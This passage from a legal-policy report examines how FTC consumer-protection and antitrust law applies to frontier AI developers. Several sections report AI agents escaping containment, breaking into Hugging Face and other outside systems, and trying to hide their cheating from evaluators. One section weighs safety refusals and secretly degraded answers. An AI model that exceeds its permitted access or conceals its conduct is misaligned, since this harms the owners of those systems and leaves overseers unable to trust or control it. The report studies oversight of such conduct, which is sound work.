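A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually pays no civil penalty. The FTC can seek one if the company knowingly broke an FTC rule, violated an earlier order, or knew that the commissioners had already condemned the same practice in a contested case. The maximum, adjusted for inflation, is now more than $50,000 per violation. The developer that skipped its test would probably owe no penalty for its first false claim. If it repeated the claim for 90 days after a final order, and a court counted each day as one violation, it could owe about $4.5 million.

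The FTC has also found it harder to recover customers' money since 2021. For decades it had obtained refunds in federal court under its power to seek injunctions, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that year in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the statute did not allow this. The agency can still seek refunds in some cases after a longer process, but a large developer considering an early release would often have little to fear financially from the FTC.

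A rule would allow penalties for knowing first offences, but the FTC can write one only against a prevalent practice and must define that practice specifically. Extinction has never happened, so a rule would have to cover something more common, such as false claims about safety tests. Rules can also be slow to make, even when few people would defend the practice. The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies took more than two years, from December 2021 to April 2024. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs. Developers might replace their models several times before the agency finished a rule on frontier AI.

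### Major questions and judges' own readings

A more ambitious rule could fail under *West Virginia v. EPA*, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for rules on major questions. In August 2024, a federal judge in Florida applied that decision to the FTC's ban on most agreements that stop workers from joining competitors. The ban would have covered about 30 million people, and the judge concluded that Congress had not clearly given the FTC such power. A few days later, a judge in Texas set the rule aside nationwide, mainly because she thought the agency had no authority to write binding rules about unfair competition.

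An FTC rule that required developers to get approval before releasing frontier models would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form. Congress has considered several AI bills without passing a licensing system, and Section 5 is worded generally and doesn't mention one. An ordinary lawsuit over a false safety claim would not face this objection, because the agency has brought similar cases for decades. The hard cases fall between these two, such as an unfairness suit in which the FTC asks a judge to stop one company from training more powerful models. The company would argue that the agency was trying to make national AI policy through a single lawsuit.

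*Loper Bright* makes the dispute over "likely" harder for the FTC to win, because judges no longer defer to agencies on unclear statutes. The Eleventh Circuit doubted the agency's reading in 2016, when judges still did. The FTC can reply that Congress deliberately left it to develop the meaning of "unfair", which *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to do. That argument is good for "unfair" but weaker for "likely", an ordinary word that Congress added in 1994 as part of a test meant to limit the agency.

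### What the law allows

The table sorts the actions the FTC might take against a frontier developer by how well existing law supports them.

| Position under existing law | Action |
|---|---|
| Clearly allowed | Sue over false claims about safety tests, safeguards or past incidents |
| Clearly allowed | Demand records to find out whether a company has broken the law |
| Clearly allowed | Sue over careless practices that have already caused consumers substantial injury they could not avoid, if the benefits do not outweigh it |
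| Arguably allowed | Sue over a specific careless practice before it injures anyone, using near misses as evidence |
| Arguably allowed | Treat a broken promise in a safety framework or a White House commitment as deception |
| Arguably allowed | Count people with no connection to the company or its product as injured consumers |
| Not allowed | Condemn frontier AI as unfair because some researchers think it might cause extinction |
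| Not allowed | Treat silence about a remote danger as deception |
| Not allowed | Require a licence for every frontier model without a new statute |

Congress could settle the most important of the disputed cases by adding one sentence to 45(n) saying that "likely" includes a significant risk of mass death, even if the probability is low. The FTC would still have to identify a careless practice, connect it to that risk and show that the benefits did not outweigh it. But a developer could no longer defend itself by arguing that the disaster was improbable.

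## What consumer protection enforcement against AI companies has achieved

The FTC has brought AI cases for years, mostly against companies that sold or used everyday products such as photo apps, shop security systems and writing tools. It also questioned frontier developers in 2023 and 2026, but by early December 2026 it had not announced a complaint against, or settlement with, any of them over how they test or contain their models.

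### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand, which the Washington Post obtained and published. The agency asked whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them, and whether OpenAI had protected its users' data. That March, a software bug had shown some users other people's chat titles and, in a few cases, payment details. The agency also asked how OpenAI assessed risk before releasing a new model, as a safety body might have done.

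Sam Altman complained that news of the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI had leaked, but said the company would cooperate. More than three years later, the FTC has not announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the inquiry. Because the agency normally keeps investigations private, the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that staff found nothing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations from the Biden years, which would have included the OpenAI inquiry, so that none of them would "unduly burden AI innovation".

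OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, five months after the FTC's demand, but the agency probably had little to do with it. Eight days after the Post's story, OpenAI and six other companies promised President Biden that outsiders would test their models. The British government then asked developers for their safety policies before its November summit. The White House and the British government were asking about severe risks, while the FTC asked mostly about privacy and false statements.

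### Rite Aid and compulsory testing

The FTC's most detailed attempt to make a company test an AI system is its order against Rite Aid. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC's complaint, the system once generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days, all for supposed sightings of the same person. Employees followed, searched or accused customers because of false matches, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl.

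The December 2023 settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Before using another automated biometric security system, the company had to assess how the system might hurt customers, test its accuracy and train the staff who would rely on it. It had to repeat the tests at least once a year and stop using the system if it could not control the risks. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, called the settlement a strong baseline for other companies.

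An order like Rite Aid's could suit a frontier developer. It would require the company to list what might go wrong before running a hacking test, test its containment under realistic conditions, repeat this for each new model, and suspend testing if the containment failed. But Rite Aid agreed to its terms, so no court had to decide whether they were specific enough to enforce. The Eleventh Circuit had struck down the LabMD order for vagueness, and a well-funded developer with a valuable model would have good reason to raise the same objection.

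The order came too late to protect many people. Rite Aid had switched the system off more than three years earlier. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, with about three years left on the ban. It therefore never had to do the facial recognition tests the order required.

Two other cases in the January 2025 staff post are more typical of what the FTC obtains. Evolv sold AI security scanners to schools and allegedly exaggerated their ability to find weapons. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred unsupported claims, but it did not require Evolv to improve its scanners. Everalbum, a photo app developer, agreed in 2021 to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. The FTC can therefore get a company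 to destroy an AI model, but in that case it acted because of how Everalbum had used the photos, and nobody had argued that the models were dangerous.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases about AI and deception. Four were against companies that had allegedly misled their own customers, in one case about a "robot lawyer". The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing assistant included a tool for producing reviews and testimonials. The tool turned a few words into a detailed review containing facts the customer had not supplied. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers, although the complaint did not identify a false review that anyone had posted.

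The three Democratic commissioners voted for the case against Rytr, and the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against it. Ferguson wrote that Rytr's tool had honest uses and that people could also write fake reviews with a pencil or a word processor. He thought the majority's theory could turn honest developers into lawbreakers and stifle a promising technology. The final order, in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

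The order lasted a year. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to reconsider old orders, and on December 22, 2025 the agency, now under Ferguson, set this one aside. The commissioners concluded that the complaint had not met the FTC Act's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The Rytr theory, that a developer is responsible for foreseeable misuse of its product, could have reached much more serious harms than fake reviews. Like Rytr's product, a frontier model that can help design a pathogen is a general tool with a few dangerous uses, and under this theory the FTC might act before anyone uses the model in an attack. The present commissioners have made clear that they dislike the theory, at least where a product has ordinary uses and nobody has proved an injury. Their decision doesn't bind a future Commission, which could also distinguish the cases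 on the ground that a review-writing tool saves honest customers time, while almost no customer has a lawful need for instructions to build a biological weapon.

### The companion chatbot study

Ferguson's FTC has been more willing to study AI products that children use. In September 2025, it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including Character Technologies and Snap, according to MLex's *US FTC begins probe of AI-powered chatbots under wide-ranging 6(b) authority* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reports that staff asked about risks to children and teenagers and about how the companies made money from users' attention. By then, parents had sued several developers over their children's suicides.

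The agency does not appear to have published any findings from the study. Some of the companies made their chatbots safer around that time, but the study did not cause all of those changes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Meta had announced new protections for teenagers earlier the same month, before the agency sent its orders.

In October 2025, Character Technologies decided to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the chatbots on its service, Character.AI, and cited questions from regulators as one reason. This is probably the best evidence that officials can change an AI product just by asking about it. But the company was also facing lawsuits, bad publicity and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, so nobody can say how much the FTC's questions contributed. Restricting who can use a product is also much simpler than changing how a developer contains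 a dangerous model.

### The 2026 investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News reported that the inquiry had begun that summer. Ruberry called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI agents. A senior official said the agency would demand information and testimony from leading developers and from the evaluator METR, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

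The breach of Hugging Face seems to have made the inquiry more urgent but not to have started it. Capelouto and Gold wrote that the FTC launched it before the OpenAI model went rogue in July. The official quoted by BNN Bloomberg said only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the breach made them more urgent. In *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, 杨 summarised a New York Post report, which also cited an official, that Ferguson had opened the inquiry before the breach and that the breach sped it up.

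The official cited by the Post also said that the FTC was not asking the companies to stop or change anything, that the inquiry should not hinder American dominance in AI, and that existing law was sufficient. The agency was hiring technologists for the work, after dismissing some of those who had joined under Lina Khan. It is reasonable for an investigator not to demand changes before reading the evidence, but the remark about dominance suggests that the agency would be reluctant to seek an order that slowed down a leading developer.

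On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Staff could use the incident records to argue that a company had been careless, or compare its marketing with its internal records to show that it had misled customers.

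Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would "engage constructively with the FTC". On October 26, the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that individuals at other AI companies had received similar orders, but the FTC's spokesperson would not name them.

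Much of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from people who did not give their names.

| Reported fact | Basis |
|---|---|
| The investigation exists and covers OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC confirmation |
| It also covers METR | Unnamed FTC official |
| Ferguson's concerns, or the inquiry itself, came before the July breach | Unnamed FTC official |
| The FTC sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC spokesperson, in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* |
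| The length and contents of the demands | One unnamed person who knew about them |
| Anthropic executives must testify | FTC spokesperson |

The details that matter most for AI safety are the least certain. The FTC could learn things that no other federal body can compel a developer to reveal if the demands cover how each company isolates its models during tests, but it will learn much less if they focus on subscription terms and privacy notices. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow a demand, and they normally publish such requests, so the public would learn more from a dispute over scope than the agency has disclosed.

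### Investigating an independent evaluator

METR's place in the inquiry is awkward. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used it for independent investigations of their security incidents. On September 30, METR's president told senators how OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating, and the FTC official confirmed the same day that METR was itself under investigation. By late October, the agency had said more organisations would receive demands but had not confirmed sending one to METR.

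FTC staff have legitimate reasons to question METR. Its researchers may know whether a company ignored a warning or gave the public an incomplete account of an incident. If a developer tells customers that independent experts examined its model, the agency also needs to know how independent they were, what they saw, and whether the company could edit their conclusions. Investors would expect regulators to ask an auditor the same questions after an accounting scandal.

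But the inquiry could make outside testing less common. METR depends on developers to give it access. A company's lawyers might refuse if they thought the government could obtain every draft and email. Evaluators might write less down, or avoid the most alarming subjects. A small non-profit would also find it much harder than OpenAI to pay lawyers to answer a 50-page demand, and its researchers would have less time to test models.

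There is no public evidence yet that a developer has cut back outside testing because of the FTC. The worry is still reasonable, because public policy increasingly relies on outside evaluators. Both the White House Accord and Illinois's new law rely on outside auditors. If evaluators expected an investigation whenever they reported a problem, fewer would want the job.

The FTC could get most of what it needs with less damage by treating METR as a witness. It could ask for final reports, relevant logs and any correspondence in which a company tried to change a finding, and say publicly that it did not suspect METR of breaking the law. Congress has gone further in aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This lets investigators concentrate on causes without deciding who pays. A similar rule for AI incident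 reports would help keep them candid, though it should not let a company hide the underlying facts.

### Florida and other plaintiffs

Some plaintiffs have asked for more than the FTC has. On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). He wanted the court to stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports.

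Uthmeier's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. In the injunction request, he added the security incidents. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes his claims that OpenAI's systems had broken their constraints, hacked other organisations' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reported the next day that, according to Uthmeier, OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. The request was still pending at that point.

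A judge seems unlikely to grant the whole request, which would result in the first consumer protection order to restrict how a company develops a frontier model. Florida's main consumer statute bans unfair and deceptive practices in terms close to Section 5 and requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so Uthmeier would face many of the same difficulties as the FTC. The term "third-party guardrails" is also vague, so a judge would have to specify who the third party was, what the guardrails had to prevent and how to tell whether they worked. The company would object that a Florida state court should not control research in California. The part of the request about minors is easier to define and enforce, and a judge could grant it without granting the rest.

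Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety, according to Curi. This is a conventional deception case. A win could bring penalties and more accurate warnings, but it would not necessarily affect how OpenAI contains a model during a hacking test.

The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is aimed more directly at containment. The group wants a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It must first show that it has the right to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions against unlawful business practices only if they have lost money or property. Since 2023 the state's Supreme Court has allowed organisations to count as a loss the staff time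 they diverted to respond to a practice, but not time spent preparing the lawsuit. Hugging Face could show a loss much more easily if it sued. By early December, no court had publicly ordered OpenAI to change its testing.

### Whether the FTC follows the President

Khan's warning to treat the FTC's investigation "with a huge grain of salt" was about the agency's independence. President Trump dismissed Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, both Democrats, in March 2025, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a federal judge ordered her reinstatement that July, but the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office during the case and ruled for him in June 2026. The FTC now has no Democratic commissioners who could dissent.

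The Rytr reversal gives Khan's argument some support, because the FTC dropped the order five months after the White House told it to look for orders to drop. But Ferguson had opposed the order in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so he hardly needed an instruction to drop it. He and Trump may simply agree on AI.

The handling of Anthropic is a more worrying example. The company had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC then confirmed testimony demands only for its executives. Curi thought the warning appeared to have been correct. Anthropic has argued with the administration over military uses of its models, and a judge has already found that the Defense Department retaliated against it. But OpenAI received a document demand of similar length on the same day, and the FTC says that people at other companies must testify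 too. Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems, which any investigator would want to examine. The public evidence is consistent with either a political motive or a normal inquiry.

Judges can still block FTC demands. In August 2025 a federal court temporarily blocked one sent to Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that had reported on extremist content on X. The judge thought the demand was probably retaliation for that reporting. Anthropic or METR could make a similar argument if it had evidence that an FTC demand was politically motivated.

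Presidential control could also make the FTC tougher on AI. Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but he has also said that the government can use existing laws against the companies, as BNN Bloomberg notes. A future President who feared extinction could tell the commissioners to make frontier developers their priority. But enforcement might last only as long as the President's interest, and a company could reasonably lobby the White House with money it should spend on containment.

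State enforcement offers some protection against this because, as Zephyr Teachout argued, a developer that satisfies one enforcer may still have to answer to others. Uthmeier is a Republican, yet he asked a court to halt OpenAI's development the day before the company signed the President's voluntary accord.

### Effects on frontier models

No consumer protection case is publicly known to have changed how a company tested, contained or released a frontier model. Two of the FTC's main actions, Rite Aid and Rytr, did not involve frontier developers. The 2023 OpenAI inquiry has no public result, and the 2026 inquiry is still at the evidence-gathering stage. Companies have deleted models, withdrawn claims, cancelled contracts and restricted children's access. These steps helped consumers, but none of them would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

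The FTC may have had effects that outsiders can't see. A company that receives a demand from the agency has to preserve its records, and its lawyers will probably ask engineers about ignored alerts before the FTC can. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Curi. Companies list many unlikely risks in these disclosures because shareholders can sue over one that they leave out. Still, Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought the FTC might force the company to redesign a model, even though the agency has no power to license models.

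Even if developers improve their containment, it will be hard to tell whether the FTC was responsible. In October the White House task force told the whole industry to report rogue behaviour immediately and fix it. States are suing, insurers and investors are asking questions, and the companies themselves want to avoid another embarrassing escape. The FTC could make its contribution clearer by publishing what it finds or obtaining an order that names a specific precaution.

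Enforcement can also be slow. The Rite Aid order came almost three and a half years after the company stopped using its system. If the FTC took as long after the July 2026 breach, its order would come around the end of 2029. A deception case based on a few documents could be much quicker, and the agency can ask a court for an injunction while a case continues. But a developer might release several generations of models before the FTC resolved a case about the one that broke into Hugging Face.

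## Where consumer and competition mandates work against safety measures

An agency that punishes a precaution can do more harm than one that acts slowly, because it can make the danger worse. The FTC could treat a model's safety restrictions as a hidden defect, and a court could treat an agreement between rivals to slow AI development as a cartel. This could happen even if nobody opposed AI safety, because officials and judges would be applying rules that Congress wrote for misleading advertisements and price-fixing.

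### The proposed statement on accuracy

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a single national AI policy with light regulation to replace differing state laws. He told the FTC to explain within 90 days when the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". His main example was a Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by their AI systems. Colorado then repealed and replaced the law, and the FTC missed its deadline by almost four months (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026).

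On July 1, 2026, the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Companies sell chatbots as tools for solving problems, which the commissioners think implies a promise to aim for the best answer the technology allows. The commissioners also cite a figure that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. They conclude that a company that secretly makes its model pursue some other goal is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, which is the test for deception. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the central sentence, which is aimed at companies that "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives".

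The commissioners' examples are political. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes one in which a developer trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" when answering a factual question. But the commissioners also apply the general rule that a good motive is no defence to deception. They exclude hallucinations, which are false answers caused by the technology's limits. They would let a company pursue other goals if it prominently told users it was doing so, but a notice in the terms of service would not be enough. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) points out that a company can argue today that its customers have no particular expectation about a model's objectives. Under the draft, the FTC would assume that customers do have one.

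Obeying a state law would not excuse deception either. The commissioners add that federal law overrides, or preempts, state law wherever the two conflict. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) takes this to mean that laws like Colorado's are probably preempted. But Moriarty notes that the commissioners never say any particular state law conflicts with the FTC Act.

This theory probably poses little threat to California's SB 53, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports, not what a model may say. A law that required models to withhold instructions for making nerve gas would be closer to the President's description, because the instructions would be truthful and the state would be forcing companies to alter them.

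### Whether a safety refusal could be deceptive

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot how a dangerous virus infects lung cells, and the model refuses because its developer is afraid of helping a terrorist. The refusal puts the developer's objective ahead of the student's, which was to get an accurate answer. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), written by a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, argues that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her objective "in the same formal sense" as an undisclosed equity goal does.

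The commissioners tried to avoid this result. In a footnote, they exempted refusals to produce speech the First Amendment does not protect, as well as limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. A model could refuse to make child abuse images or to write code for breaking into a bank. But the First Amendment protects most scientific information, including facts that might help someone make a weapon, and neither exemption deals specifically with biosecurity. The table gives a rough assessment of five safety measures under the commissioners' wording.

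| Undisclosed safety measure | Do the exemptions cover it? | Risk of a deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses to write malicious code | Yes, as cybersecurity | Very low |
| Model openly refuses the student's question | Unclear | Low, because she can see the refusal |
| Model secretly gives her a weaker answer | Unclear | High |
| Developer removes virology papers from the training data | Unclear | Moderate |
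| AI agent stops to ask for approval before entering an outside system | Probably, as cybersecurity | Low |

An open refusal is fairly safe because the user knows she did not get an answer. She might still complain that she paid for a more helpful product. But developers design all current models to withhold dangerous information, as ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) notes, so a reasonable customer probably expects some refusals.

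Hidden restrictions are riskier. A developer might want its model to give a suspected attacker a vague answer, because an attacker who sees an open refusal knows to rephrase the question and try again. But the draft, as ZwillGen quotes it, targets developers who deliberately "produce a worse output in service of another objective", and an intentionally vague answer fits that description. The developer's good motive would not help. The developer also could not defend itself by showing that the vague answer had prevented an attack, because the FTC does not weigh harms against benefits in deception cases.

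Under the draft, a deliberate precaution could carry more legal risk than an accident, the reverse of what anyone worried about loss of control would want. If a model misled its users because its developer had failed to control it, the FTC might blame the limits of the technology and object only if the company had exaggerated the model's reliability. But a developer that deliberately restricted the model without disclosing it might have broken the law.

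The commissioners are unlikely to sue a company for refusing to help with a pathogen, because their examples concern ideology. The greater risk is that company lawyers will advise against hidden safeguards, or that someone else will use the FTC's reasoning in a lawsuit. Florida courts, for instance, give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and private citizens can sue under the state's main consumer statute.

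### The comments on the draft

Even groups that shared some of the FTC's aims asked for changes. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for small software companies, supported action against developers that secretly make their products less accurate. Its *Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) also asked the FTC to confirm that filtering content for safety is not deceptive if the developer clearly discloses the filter at or near the point of use. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), by two policy researchers, agreed that differing state laws were a problem but opposed having federal officials police AI models' output. The Cato Institute took a similar position.

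Civil rights and consumer groups wanted the FTC to drop the draft. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejected the idea that removing bias from an AI system makes it less accurate and deceives consumers. The ACLU (2026) called the draft a "thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw it.

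The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued in joint comments that there is no neutral model for a developer to distort. After its first round of training, a language model can predict the next word but is of little use as an assistant. Developers then train it to answer questions, partly by asking people which answers they prefer. On this view, a model that refuses dangerous requests is no more "steered" than one that grants them.

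Many commenters relied on the First Amendment. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) recalled that in 2004 the FTC's chair declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because officials could not judge the slogan without judging the news. This argument would protect a developer that chose to make its model refuse requests, but it could also obstruct a legislature that wanted to require refusals. If judges regard a model's answers as its developer's speech, they may be as suspicious of a required safety filter as of a required disclaimer.

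Few of the lawyers who examined the claim about state law found it persuasive. Sayyed, Moriarty and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) all doubted there was a real conflict. A company can usually obey a state law and also tell its customers what it has done.

Moriarty, who advised Lina Khan at the FTC, also questioned Ferguson's consistency. When the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, Ferguson dissented, arguing that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint isn't public, but several states have accused Snap of advertising a chatbot as safe for children when it gave a 13-year-old dangerous advice. If the FTC's complaint was similar, Ferguson was more willing to use deception law against political bias than against a broken promise about safety.

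At the end of August 2026, the FTC's entry in the Federal Register still described the statement as proposed, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not bind a court.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law creates a more direct conflict. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An AI developer may delay its own model as long as it likes, but if two rivals agree to delay theirs, customers wait longer for better products. Courts have long been hostile to agreements that limit output. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

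Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that anyone who thought competition too dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception. AI developers who agreed to slow down because a race might kill everyone would be making the same argument about a greater danger.

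Rivals can still cooperate in ways that do not restrict what they sell. They can warn one another about vulnerabilities or design a common test, and a court would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement on how to measure a danger therefore carries much less legal risk than an agreement on when to release a product. The risk is somewhere in between if all the leading developers promise to hold back any model that fails a shared test.

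### The request for an exemption

Dario Amodei seems to have read the law much the same way. In September 2026, he called for a deliberate slowdown and wrote that developers would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman then promised OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators.

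Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including Altman's and Amodei's remark about needing a waiver. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the alleged harm is to paying subscribers.

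The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Companies do not break the Sherman Act by watching one another and independently making the same choice, and matching a rival's commitment on evaluators is not the same as agreeing to delay a product. Still, company lawyers have good reason to be nervous about any discussion of pace, because the FTC has treated even unaccepted invitations to collude as unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to suggest how a price war might end. Amodei has a good answer to any similar charge, because he asked for the government's permission. But a developer could face legal claims both for racing ahead of more careful rivals, as in Khan's penny candy argument, and for agreeing with them not to race.

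Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations, as Godoy reported. The combination is worse than either request alone because cartels usually fail when an outsider competes with them. If four companies agree to improve their products more slowly, a fifth can take their customers. The exemption would protect the four from lawsuits, and a costly licence might protect them from the fifth.

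The members of such a cartel would also save money. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on their next model. If they all stopped for six months, together they would save $20 billion while subscribers kept paying for the existing models. They would save it whether or not the halt made anyone safer, so officials can't treat a company's willingness to stop as proof of good faith. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

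### Legal routes to a coordinated slowdown

AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to attach one to defence legislation. A statutory exemption would give companies the most protection, since it could block private lawsuits as well as government ones. It could also outlast its purpose. Congress gave insurers an antitrust exemption in 1945 and did not withdraw it from health insurers until 2021.

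The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a more controlled version. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials then monitor what the companies do. The government used this system to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies could still use their meetings to learn about one another's commercial plans.

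Officials could instead publish guidance on the kinds of safety cooperation they would not challenge. The FTC and the Justice Department issued such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, telling companies that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether AI safety cooperation needs similar guidance or whether existing law already allows it. Guidance is quick to write, but it does not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Vague guidance could also let companies describe a delay made for commercial reasons as a safety measure.

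A government-run standard would remove the need for an agreement among developers. If the law required every frontier model to pass a test before release, no developer would have to trust its rivals. However, the largest companies might lobby for a test only they could afford. The standard would also have to be legally binding. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. A voluntary accord on the pace of AI development would therefore not be lawful merely because the President had hosted the signing. The existing White House Accord is less exposed to an antitrust challenge, since the companies promised controls and audits, not delays.

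People who oppose an exemption may still want rivals to talk about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse but propose another structure for those talks. Any American solution would leave the companies exposed to competition law in Europe. Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to exempt an agreement in advance. Now they have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, and Constantin observes that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver.

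### What a consumer agency counts

Both conflicts arise partly from what officials measure. The FTC regularly announces how much money it has returned to consumers, and has compared consumers' savings with enforcement costs in past performance reports. Antitrust economists ask whether an agreement will raise prices, reduce output or leave buyers with less choice. These are sensible measures for fraud and price-fixing, and they let Congress check whether the agency is doing its job.

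Complaints and economic estimates capture the harm from a safety restriction more readily than the benefit. Suppose users send a chatbot a billion requests a day, and a new filter wrongly refuses one in 10,000. That makes 100,000 wrong refusals a day, and some of the users affected will complain or ask for refunds. If the filter also stops one terrorist attack in ten years, nobody will report that benefit to the FTC, and the developer itself may never know. An honest official guided by complaints would conclude that the filter harmed consumers. Likewise, an economist can estimate what subscribers lose when a model arrives six months late, but has no comparable figure for a disaster that the delay prevented.

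Officials can correct some of this bias. Economists also consider quality, which includes safety. But buyers mostly pay for their own safety, and most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the company whose model helped cause it. ICLE reminded the FTC that it can do harm both by acting wrongly and by wrongly failing to act. Before challenging a restriction, the FTC could ask the developer what danger the restriction was meant to prevent and ask a safety body whether that danger was real.

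### Disclosure and legislation

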